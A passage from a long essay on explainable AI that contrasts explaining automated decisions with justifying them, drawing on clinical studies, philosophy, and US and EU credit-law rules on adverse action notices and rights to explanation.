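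*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found in a small experiment that explanations did not improve participants' accuracy. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 33.7% of the time before and after they saw an explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, concludes that clinicians often can't reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and that explanations have mixed effects.

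The type of explanation may account for some of this variation. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several, explanations based on similar examples or medical concepts were associated with both better results and better opinions of the system. Feature attributions more often improved only the opinions. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with non-experts in which examples were the only explanations that improved performance. On an income-prediction task, people who saw the important features marked did worse than the control group.

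The theorems suggest why examples might work better. A doctor who sees two similar patients with their confirmed diagnoses learns something about the disease that isn't in the model's output. But examples don't always help. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI and 15.7 days when they saw estimates from a model that was itself off by 9.4 days. When the researchers added explanations that compared parts of each image with images from the training data, the clinicians' error fell to 14.3 days, a change too small to distinguish from chance with so few people.

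Individual clinicians varied widely around these averages. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. Clinicians normally work out a fetus's age from measurements, not by eye, and Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some lost trust because the explanations didn't match their own way of judging the images. Neither the clinicians' age nor their clinical experience predicted who would benefit.

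## The difference between explaining a decision and justifying it

People who understand a model completely can still disagree about whether anyone should use it. Suppose a parcel depot decides whom to interview by a rule that it publishes in full:

score = test result (0 to 10) + years of warehouse experience − 1 for every 10 minutes of travel to work

Anyone with 8 points or more gets an interview. A trained model produced the rule, and the depot's computer follows it exactly. An applicant with a test result of 7, four years' experience and a 40-minute journey scores 7 + 4 − 4 = 7 and gets no interview.

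The depot's manager thinks the rule is fair, because people with long journeys tend to leave within months and their training is wasted. The applicant replies that she lives far away because she can't afford the rents nearby. A union official doesn't mind the depot counting travel time, but thinks it should have tried running a minibus first. All three agree on what the model does, so a better explanation of it wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

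### Two meanings of "reason"

The applicant's journey is a reason *why* she got no interview, since it lowered her score. The dispute is about whether it is a reason *for* turning her down. An *explanatory reason* helps bring about a decision, while a *normative reason*, or justifying reason, is a fact that counts in favour of it. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) gives an example: the fact that people are dying is a normative reason to give money to Doctors Without Borders. If somebody gives only to look good, that fact still counts in favour of her gift but doesn't explain it.

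Knoks and Slavkovik hold that any sensible account of a moral choice needs a standard for actions and a way to tell relevant features from irrelevant ones. The depot's rule contains neither. Travel time is just a number that lowers the score, and the rule would use shoe size the same way if shoe size predicted who leaves.

A decision can also have a justification that played no part in it. Suppose a manager rejects an applicant for a driving job because he dislikes her accent, then discovers that she has no driving licence. He can now show that rejecting her was permissible, but not that he did it for a good reason. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar calls this kind of defence a "mere justification", as opposed to an explanation of how and why the decision came about.

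### What the depot's rule leaves out

Judging whether the depot's decisions are justified requires facts that the rule doesn't contain, such as how often recruits with long journeys leave. Suppose 30% of them leave within six months, compared with 20% of other recruits. If the depot rejected every applicant with a long journey, it would turn away 70 people who would have stayed for every 30 who would have left.

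Justifying a decision also requires a standard. Two people who know the figures can still disagree if one thinks an employer may hire whoever is cheapest to train and the other thinks it should judge applicants only by how well they would do the work.

The case for penalising long journeys also depends on the alternatives. It becomes much weaker if a minibus would cut the 30% to 22% at little cost.

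Finally, somebody chose what the model would predict and which data it would learn from. The depot trained its model to predict who would stay for six months. If it had predicted how many parcels people sort correctly, travel time might not have counted. The records may also come from years when the early shift began before the first bus, in which case the depot is penalising applicants for a problem it caused.

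Real targets can go wrong in the same way. Huang and Grote mention models that used patients' past health care costs to measure how much care they needed. Selbst and Barocas point out that a lender can aim to minimise defaults, maximise profit or reach people other lenders overlook, and that each aim may lead to a different model. Lenders can also use the same output differently. One might refuse everyone with a predicted risk of default above 50%, while a credit union might send everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer.

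In another of Selbst and Barocas's examples, a predatory lender uses predictions of default to find people in poor areas and charge them more than their risk warrants. Anyone can condemn this without knowing how the model works. They conclude that questions about justifying a model are often "just questions about policy in disguise".

Sometimes a description of how a decision was made seems to be enough to judge it. Zerilli imagines a tool that rates a man as likely to reoffend because he is Hispanic and his sibling has a conviction for union picketing. The man could challenge the rating on that basis alone, but only because the law already sets the standard. Zerilli accepts that readers need to know the norms of the field. A rule is also easier to condemn than to approve, since one forbidden factor may be enough to condemn it, while approval also requires that nothing is wrong with the target,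 the data or the alternatives.

### From the model to the world

Scientists face a similar gap when they explain a model in order to learn about nature. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, ask whether a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it together justify a claim about how the phenomenon works. They write the chain as

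f ← h ← g

where f is the phenomenon, h is the model that approximates it and g is the explanation that approximates the model. Researchers test reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither test checks whether the model reaches its answers in the way that nature does. Oh and Jin argue that this would remain true even if both were perfect.

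In the easiest of their three cases, neural networks detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays partly from the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Saliency maps correctly highlighted the markers. The X-rays of infected and healthy people had come from different sources, and the networks lost about half of their performance at new hospitals.

Testing at new hospitals can't expose a false cue that works everywhere. Suppose sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can reach. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on signs of disease will make the same predictions. To tell the models apart, researchers need a case where sick and healthy patients have the same posture, such as a ward that positions all its patients identically. They need to know something about the field to look for such a case.

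The problem remains even in the last case, where the model is right about every possible input. Suppose a plant grows one leaf on the first day, two on the second, three on the third and so on. One model adds up each day's new leaves, and another calculates n(n + 1)/2, where n is the number of days. Both correctly predict 5,050 leaves after 100 days. A faithful explanation of the first model describes how the leaves accumulate, while a faithful explanation of the second describes a multiplication that doesn't happen in the plant. A scientist who has only one of the models can't tell from its reliability or the explanation's faithfulness whether it calculates the total the way the plant produces it.

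Oh and Jin add that credentials can't justify a true belief if they would be just as good were the belief false. This seems too strong as a general principle, because it would rule out most ordinary evidence. A usually accurate thermometer can justify a belief about the temperature, even though it would look the same on the rare occasions when it is wrong. But their conclusion doesn't need the principle. If 60% of perfectly reliable models worked as nature does, the scientist could be 60% confident in her explanation as an account of the plant, but she would have to get that percentage from something other than the two tests.

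Researchers could instead allow only models whose parts match the known causes of the phenomenon. A faithful explanation of such a model would describe real causes, but only because the researchers had built them into the model. The model could also still compute each step differently from how it happens in reality. Oh and Jin therefore think that explanations can suggest hypotheses, but that scientists must support these with other evidence. The diabetes researchers did this when they measured the distance between fat cells and islets.

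### Does the same hold for moral claims?

Oh and Jin write only about scientific claims, but there is a good case for extending their argument to moral claims.

A second depot might use the same rule with the same accuracy, but its shifts start after the first buses arrive, and it has tried a minibus that hardly anyone used. The first depot's early shift starts before any bus runs, and it has tried nothing. The two models are equally reliable and the same explanation is faithful to both, yet the case against the first depot is much stronger. Reliability and faithfulness, however high, therefore can't settle whether a depot's use of the rule is justified.

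The two cases lack different things, though. An experiment on the plant could show how its leaves accumulate. A trial could show how many people would use a minibus, but not what an employer owes to people who live far away. Training a model on moral verdicts wouldn't help either. If the model learned to predict what an ethics committee would approve, its reliability would show only that it agreed with the committee.

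### What the refused person needs

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a moral right to explanation. As Huang and Grote present her view, the right rests on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which includes navigating the rules institutions apply to them and contesting bad decisions. One of her cases is Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder. Employers turned him down for low-skill service jobs after he took personality tests.

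Critics, including Grote, object that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to use such explanations. Huang and Grote test this objection on counterfactual explanations, the easiest kind to understand. They ask whether these explanations help a person contest a decision, not whether they help with recourse or justify using the model. The burden of proof also differs, because a person who contests a decision has to find the error herself, while developers and the institutions that use a model have to show that it is reliable.

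Huang and Grote ask only that the person have enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. Even so, the right counterfactual often doesn't provide enough evidence to trigger one.

| Fault | Counterfactual that would point to it | What else the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Kenji's race affected a hiring decision | He would have got the job if he were white | Perhaps nothing |
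| Behm's personality tests counted his illness against him | He would have got an interview with a better test result | Evidence that his illness lowered the result and doesn't affect his work |
| The pattern linking vegan diets to fatigue doesn't fit Yaojun | His predicted risk would be lower if he weren't vegan | Knowledge of iron, anaemia and thalassemia |
| Aisha's debt-to-income ratio is wrong on file | She would have got the mortgage with a ratio below a stated figure | Her correct ratio, and the luck to receive this counterfactual |

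The number of counterfactuals to check grows quickly with the number of forbidden features. If an employer's model favours only white men, a Black woman might still be rejected if she changed only her race or only her sex in the application. The discrimination would appear only when she changed both. Two forbidden features give three combinations to check, and ten give 1,023. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to release can also leave out the damaging ones.

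Counterfactuals about one person cannot reveal some of a model's faults. If a hospital's model predicts costs instead of medical need, a patient can learn exactly what would have changed her score without discovering that the score measures the wrong thing.

Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model themselves, with help from a case worker, an idea they take from Vredenburgh. Behm could then ask about his test result and his race instead of learning that a PhD would have got him the job. Institutions would have to limit the number of questions, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Case workers also cost money, so Vredenburgh's view survives the objection about knowledge only if institutions pay for help as well as explanations.

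Even helpful advice can give an institution more power. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what to change in order to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents could hardly ignore the advice, but they couldn't check whether it made sense.

### Do people ask more of machines than of each other?

Zerilli thinks that a machine doing a person's job should normally face the same demands as the person. Bank managers, for example, never had to answer a thousand hypothetical questions about refusing a loan. When a council limits the height of buildings, it says that it wants to protect local parks and believes tall buildings would spoil them. Residents can judge the decision from those reasons, without scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that a short account of a model's "beliefs" and "goals" can often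 serve the same purpose, if it allows people to predict the model's decisions well.

Two accounts of a model can predict its outputs equally well and still call for different verdicts. Rudin objects that an explanation of COMPAS may cite race even if the tool uses only age and criminal history. Zerilli admits that this would be somewhat misleading, but still thinks the explanation is valuable if it predicts the scores. For someone deciding whether the tool is lawful or fair, it matters whether the tool uses race or uses criminal records that reflect unequal policing, because the objections and remedies differ.

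Lazar has another answer to the charge of a double standard. Officials can say what procedure they followed, what evidence they used, whether they treated similar cases alike and who authorised them to decide, all without revealing their private motives. People who run a model can answer the same questions, so both can be held to the same standard.

There may even be reason to ask more of them, because their effects can be more widespread. A prejudiced bank manager can do a great deal of harm, but mostly in one branch. Lazar observes that the head of the company behind COMPAS could influence bail decisions in many places by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

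### Judging a model by its results

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023) doubts that models can provide the explanations people want. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long history of borrowing. That fact affected the outcome, but the applicant may also want to know why it counts. A long history might show that people handle credit responsibly, or it might just be common among the wealthy, which would make the rule less fair. The bank may have an answer that it keeps secret, but the model has no answer to give. Taylor compares asking a model for reasons to asking a cloud why it rained.

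She also thinks a right to explanation would require much more openness than anyone expected of actuaries and bank managers. She doesn't treat this as decisive, but it means the case for the right has to be very strong. She would instead judge automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object without knowing why it does.

Taylor admits it is unclear how well this would protect fairness and individual autonomy. A lender might refuse men and women at equal rates and have very few defaults, yet still refuse our loan applicant because a clerk mixed up two files. The lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so some of the most important outcomes are missing.

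Outcomes are a better guide in medicine, where doctors use some treatments that work for reasons nobody understands. Lazar accepts this but points out that researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, and that patients often have good grounds to trust their doctors, who want them to recover. A defendant awaiting a bail decision usually has neither assurance. Lazar also thinks good outcomes aren't enough, since people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

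### What the public is owed

Lazar argues that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the people they decide about. In his view, those who hold power must have the right to use it and must stay within proper limits. Citizens must be able to check that they meet both conditions, which he calls the *publicity requirement*. In his example, a town picks 1,000 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. When a constable orders somebody to pick up litter, she can't show that she has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any.

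This view makes some practical problems easier. An institution must be able to explain any of its decisions on request, but doesn't have to explain every one. If people would exploit a published rule, the institution can explain the rule privately to elected representatives.

Pamuk objects that a system can pass Lazar's tests and still be unjust. When the pandemic stopped school exams, the British government assigned A-level grades using a formula based partly on each school's past results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Yet the education secretary had authorised the formula, it followed clear rules, and it didn't discriminate by sex, race or any other legally protected category.

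Lazar could reply that he also requires that power serve justified aims, so he need not approve of the formula. But the explanations he asks for mostly concern procedure and authority, and the public would not have learned from them whether the aims were worth what was given up for them.

Pamuk therefore wants officials to give *system-level justifications*. They would have to defend the target they chose, how well the system's training serves it, and how the system distributes benefits and burdens. In the A-level case, the government said it wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results close to past averages, and people could connect those aims to the students who lost out. After protests, the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts.

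Publishing a tool's technical details is no substitute for justifying its design. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania released unusually full information about a tool that scores the risk to children whom callers report to its welfare service. Researchers used this information to reach conflicting conclusions about racial bias. According to Pamuk, officials never publicly defended the value judgements in the tool's design.

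Her proposal relies on an attentive public and on officials who face consequences for bad answers, and she concedes that neither is certain. It also does least for people without political influence. One of her cases is an American policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support of terrorist groups and revoking the visas of those it flags. The students can't vote, and a majority of those who can might be satisfied with the government's answer. A student whom the system has mistaken for someone else needs to see the evidence, whatever the public thinks of the policy.

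### Would documents be enough?

Selbst and Barocas want developers to write down the choices they make while building a model. Their main proposal is an *algorithmic impact statement*, based on the environmental impact statements that American agencies prepare for large projects. Developers would record the target, the data, the features considered, and the options they rejected and why. They would also predict the effects of each option, including doing nothing. They could publish the statement or keep it private until a court or regulator asked for it.

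In a hypothetical lawsuit, a credit model that uses social media data predicts default reliably but refuses Black applicants more often. If the judge relies on intuition, a lawyer asks the engineer what social media has to do with credit, and the engineer can answer only that "the data says so". If the team kept records, the lawyer can also ask why the team chose that data and what else it tried.

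Documents like these supply much of what the depot's rule leaves out, including the target, the data and the alternatives. They don't supply a standard for judging the developers' reasons, so readers still have to decide, partly by intuition, whether those reasons were good enough. But people have far more experience of judging choices, such as whether an employer looked for a cheaper or kinder option, than of judging why someone's web browser predicts how long they stay in a job. They can also question the person who made the choice.

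Records can show that developers tested a strange pattern on new data and looked for errors, but this care does not explain why the pattern holds. Finding that out requires further research. Selbst and Barocas claim only that such care can sometimes justify using a model nobody finds intuitive.

The documents also come from the people whose choices are in question. A company can write a plausible account of its reasons after the event, and that account may be as unfaithful as any heat map. Dated drafts and testimony under oath make such an account harder to invent. Even an honest statement covers only the options that somebody thought of. If the depot's statement never mentions a minibus, the union official can't learn from it whether one would have worked, but she can learn that nobody at the depot recorded considering one.

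## What credit law asks of an explanation

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) was amended in 1976, long before any of them used machine learning. A federal regulation, Regulation B, sets out the details. A lender that rejects an applicant must give her the "principal reasons" or tell her she can ask for them. Lawyers call a letter that does this an *adverse action notice*, and our applicant received one.

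### What the notice is for

Shanklin and colleagues find the purposes of these notices in the law's history. Legislators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their refusals. Legislators also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so they could improve their applications or correct errors.

These purposes require different information. Deterrence works only if the letter gives the real reasons, since a lender that refused someone because of her race could otherwise write "insufficient income". To learn from the letter, an applicant needs to know whether a factor counted for or against her. To correct an error, she needs to know what information the lender has on file about her.

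The official wording serves deterrence best. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the commentary on Regulation B by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and must include every principal reason. But it need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB sets no number of reasons, though it considers more than four unlikely to help.

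This wording deals with the gap between the explanation and the model, but not the gap between description and verdict. In one of its examples, "age of automobile", the lender has to tell an applicant if the age of her car was an actual reason for the refusal, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain the connection, which fits Selbst and Barocas's complaint that credit law deals almost entirely with inscrutability.

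Even the demand for accuracy leaves a lender some freedom. The commentary accepts two methods of choosing reasons, along with any other method that gives substantially similar results. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. The other compares them with the average among all applicants. In both, the reasons are the factors on which she fell furthest below the average. Suppose the averages for our lender's formula, with its pass mark of 60, look like this:

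| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | 32 |
| Years in job | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −5 | −10 |
| Total | 45 | 60 | 62 |

By the first method, she fell 10 points short on income and 5 on missed payments, and her years in the job were no problem. By the second, she fell 15 points short on years in the job and 2 on income, and the missed payment was no problem. The regulator accepts both methods, so a letter with one reason would give either "income" or "length of employment" for the same refusal by the same model, depending on the method used.

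### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that the duty to give accurate reasons applied just as fully when they used complex algorithms. In a second circular, from 2023, it warned them not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day during a review, and the withdrawal isn't necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*.

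A lender that uses a neural network must still give its actual reasons. The circulars had only spelled out what the Act, the regulation and the commentary already required, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that withdrawing them did not affect any of those. But applicants can no longer cite the clearest official statement of this duty.

The CFPB made a larger change on 22 April 2026, when it issued a rule removing the *effects test* from Regulation B. Under that test, which the regulation had recognised for decades, a lending practice with a discriminatory effect could be unlawful if the lender couldn't justify it, even if the lender didn't mean to discriminate. The new rule, which the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises, states that the Act doesn't recognise this kind of liability. The ban on intentional discrimination and the duty to give reasons remain.

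Suppose our lender's points for years in the same job lead it to refuse more women than men, because more women have recently left work to care for somebody. Under the effects test, a court could ask whether the lender had a good business reason for the rule. With or without the test, the lender would write "length of employment" in its refusal letters, which don't show how many women it refuses. The effects test was the part of the regulation that required facts about groups and a justification, so without it applicants still get a description of the decision but have fewer legal grounds for objecting to it.

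The change may not last, because two lawsuits challenge it. The revised regulation took effect on 21 July 2026, and Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog on consumer finance law, reports that the plaintiffs in the first lawsuit did not ask the court to suspend it while the case proceeds. Both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. The plaintiffs say that the Act permits claims based on effects, so the regulator had no power to abolish them. According to the blog, the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the regulator because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports such claims. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on 29 October, according to an announcement from the plaintiffs' side (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

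### A notice that omits the most useful reasons

Researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, have proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons in a notice, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues analyse it as a test of what the law requires. It works like this:

1. Group related features into factors that a letter can name, such as "credit history".
2. Choose a reference applicant whom the model approves.
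3. Divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors by their Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The score is the *log-odds* of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the applicant will not repay, so a higher score means a higher risk.

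In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, an applicant has four faults. Her credit history is short and her *utilisation* is high, meaning she has borrowed most of what her existing lenders allow. These two faults add 4 to her score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and many recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently of the other faults. The Shapley method gives the two interacting faults 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries.

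Suppose the reference applicant has a score of −8 and the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 10%. The four faults add 9.5 to that score, so the refused applicant has a score of 1.5 and a risk of 82%.

| Fault corrected | Shapley value | Drop in score if corrected alone | New risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 18% | refused |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 27% | refused |
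| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 8% | approved |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 8% | approved |

She would get the loan by correcting either of the faults that the notice leaves out. If she corrected only faults that it names, she would have to correct both. If the high utilisation were a mistake in her file, the notice would give her no reason to look for it.

The bank could avoid the problem here by giving all four reasons, which the commentary allows. But a real model may have dozens of factors, and any short list would leave some out.

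### What the law's purposes settle

The bank had to choose a reference applicant and a way to handle interactions. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law helps much more with the first choice than the second.

A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with somebody who met the standard for approval. One of the two official methods uses people who only just met it. An applicant also learns more about where she fell short by comparing herself with them than with somebody whose finances are excellent. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference near the decision boundary. The Wells Fargo procedure permits this, but its published illustration uses an applicant at the 75th percentile, a favourable level, on every factor.

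The official wording supports them less than the purposes do, because the other approved method uses the average of all applicants, many of whom may be far from the boundary.

A reference near the boundary doesn't settle how to treat the interaction either. Suppose the bank looks for an approved applicant with a risk of 8% who has the same late payments and inquiries as the refused one. She could have a longer credit history, lower utilisation, or both. If only her credit history differs, it gets all 4 points. If only her utilisation differs, that gets all 4, and if both differ, they get 2 each. The letters would differ even though all three reference applicants have the same score and so are equally close to the boundary.

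The bank has a good reason to divide the 4 points between the two faults, since it would otherwise count the same effect twice. But this supports the bank's ranking only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the difference in score, and the regulation doesn't define them that way. The reasons are meant to help applicants, which suggests naming the faults whose correction would improve the application most.

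Ranking faults by the effect of correcting each one alone would fail with the strict lender, which denies credit for either fault. If an applicant has both, correcting one would not change the decision, so each fault would score zero and the lender would have no basis for naming either in its letter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the bank has to justify its ranking in terms of the law's purposes, which do not supply an alternative ranking.

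Much of the difficulty comes from the form of the notice. The bank could write that a short credit history and high utilisation counted against the applicant only in combination. The commentary neither requires nor forbids such a sentence.

### What a list of reasons assumes

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan examined principal reasons and counterfactuals together in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). Both kinds of explanation pick out a few features, withhold the rest, and are useful only under assumptions that are easy to overlook.

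One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. This fails when our applicant raises their income by taking a better-paid job, because the move also resets their years of employment. Another assumption is that the training data show how hard different changes are, but only the applicant knows that.

Barocas and colleagues also question the assumption that a feature matters only to the decision at hand. If the letter lists "length of employment" as a reason, our applicant might turn down a better job to protect her chances of a loan, and lose more in wages than the loan was worth to her. The lender can't weigh this for her because it sees only her credit file. To do so, it would have to learn much more about her life and decide what was good for her.

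The last assumption is that the model stays the same over time, responds to each feature in one direction and gives only a yes or a no. Suppose our applicant stays in her job for the three years she needs. By then, the lender may have trained a new model in which length of employment counts for less. The lender may also approve her at a higher interest rate than she can afford, a possibility left out of her letter, which covered only approval or denial.

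Some of these problems are easy to reduce. For example, a lender could promise to honour its advice for a year. But the law doesn't require this, and the shorter and simpler the letter is, the less an applicant can tell which assumptions apply to her.

### A convenient choice of explanation

So far, we have assumed that the lender chooses its explanation method in good faith. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues drop that assumption in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They call a context *adversarial* when the giver and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. A refused applicant may want to find an error or a forbidden reason, and the lender would prefer that she not find one. Since several methods, settings and reference inputs are defensible, the lender can choose whichever gives the least troublesome result.

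Suppose a lender's model receives both income and postcode but approves people solely by postcode. Suppose also that everyone in a rich postcode has a high income and everyone in a poor one has a low income. The interventional version of SHAP attributes the whole decision to postcode, while the conditional version divides it equally between postcode and income. If a letter has room for only one reason, a lender that wants to avoid mentioning postcode can use the conditional version and give income as the reason, since the two are tied.

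American law forbids that letter, because postcode was the actual reason and the lender left it out. But the applicant can't discover the omission, and an investigator could do so only with access to the model. The choice between reference applicants is harder to police. One bank compares its applicant with somebody who has a longer credit history, and the other compares her with somebody who has lower credit utilisation. Both tell her the truth, so neither has obviously broken the rule about accuracy.

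Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanation methods are unsuitable for achieving the aims of transparency laws in such settings. This seems right for an applicant who has only the letter, but it is less clear for a regulator. A lender that gives a reason in writing makes a claim that somebody can later check against the model, and it risks a penalty if the claim is false. Regulators could also make lenders choose one explanation method in advance and use it for every applicant. Lenders would still choose the method that suited them best overall, but they couldn't switch methods for awkward cases.

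### The European rules

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. It entitles people subject to these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing for them, rather than to a list of principal reasons. Lawyers have argued about whether the GDPR's binding articles create a "right to explanation". The articles don't use that phrase, though an introductory recital mentions an explanation of the decision.

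*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes how differently people read these words. The Amsterdam court of appeal required only the general weight of each factor across all cases. An adviser to the European Court of Justice wanted both those weights and the reasons for the individual result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court itself ruled that an agency's score already counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so a lender can't escape the rules by buying a score.

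The Court said more about what an explanation must contain in its Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found the customer's credit too weak. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency claims some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

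An explanation of how different data would have changed the result is a counterfactual, so the judgment may lead lenders to give counterfactuals. A lender can still choose which of the many possible ones to give.

EU countries had to apply the rules of a new consumer credit directive from 20 November 2026. Under its Article 18(8), a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involved automated processing of personal data can demand a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their own point of view and ask for a review. The directive covers more cases than the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, because it also applies when automated processing was only part of the assessment.

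Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives another right to people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system. They can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act as adopted in 2024 set this article to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The date may matter little for ordinary consumer loans. Article 86(3) limits the right to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it, and Górski takes this to mean that the directive governs credit scoring instead. That reading seems too broad, because the directive doesn't cover mortgages.

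### Does the law require a justification?

In an August 2026 article, Górski argues that European lenders owe consumers a justification as well as a technical explanation. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the *context of justification*, which is the case they can make for it. We expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not a description of her brain activity or passing thoughts during the trial. A judge who consults an expert also can't justify a ruling just by saying that the expert decided it, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score it bought.

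Górski argues that tools such as SHAP were made for developers, while consumers need knowledge they can act on. When he and his colleagues showed lawyers texts with the important passages marked, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret them. A list of weights would therefore formally satisfy the law without helping the consumer, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". In support, he cites European guidelines on automated decisions, under which a company should say which categories of data it uses and why it considers them relevant. He also notes that Article 18(8) requires the "significance" and "effects" of the processing to be explained as well as its logic.

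The guidelines are his best evidence, because "why is this relevant?" is a question about justification. The wording of Article 18(8) is weaker evidence, because an applicant can learn that an automated score was decisive in the refusal of her loan without learning whether the lender should have used it.

Knowledge that a consumer can act on is also different from a justification. If the lender tells our applicant that three more years in her job would have got her the loan, she can use that information, but it doesn't justify the lender's decision. Evidence that borrowers with short employment default twice as often would go some way towards justifying the rule, but it wouldn't tell her how long she has to wait. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which Górski doesn't discuss, already requires an explanation that a customer can understand rather than a bare formula, but it doesn't require the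 agency to defend its decision.

The comparison with judges also has a weak point. A judge has to apply the law, and a higher court can check her reasons. A bank generally has no duty to lend, so its refusal may not have to follow from any legal rule. It could write "we lend only to people with a risk below 10%", which is a kind of reason, but our applicant would want to know why the bank thinks her risk is higher.

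The most serious objection is that a justification may have nothing to do with how the lender decided. American legislators wanted lenders to state their actual reasons because they feared lenders would give more respectable ones instead. Górski describes justification as external and persuasive, and suggests that language models could write it, constrained by a layer of logical rules. But a language model could easily write a persuasive defence of a refusal that really depended on the applicant's postcode. Górski does propose giving the language model the results of explanation methods to work from, and his broad reading of the law includes technical explanations as well as justifications. The objection therefore applies more to replacing explanations with justifications, which his title seems to recommend, than to requiring both.

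Article 18(3) of the directive sets a standard for the data a lender uses. Lenders must assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other economic circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. If our applicant thinks a lender shouldn't count her years in the job against her, this standard gives her an argument. She still needs a faithful explanation under Article 18(8) to find out that the lender counted them.

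## When language models explain themselves

A language model can answer a question and also explain its answer in ordinary sentences. If our applicant's lender used one, she might read, "I recommended refusal because five years in one job is too short to show a stable income." A heat map over her application form could mark the same entry, but she would have to work out why it should matter. The word "because" introduces both an explanatory reason (the entry lowered her assessment) and a justifying one (the entry is a good reason to refuse her), and either claim could be false while the other is true.

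*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compares forms of explanation on a fact-checking task. Highlighting can mark "Rodney" and "California" as important, but marking separate words can't show that the claim and the evidence refer to the same Rodney. A sentence can state that connection, but it can also state things that aren't in the input.

### Before the answer and after it

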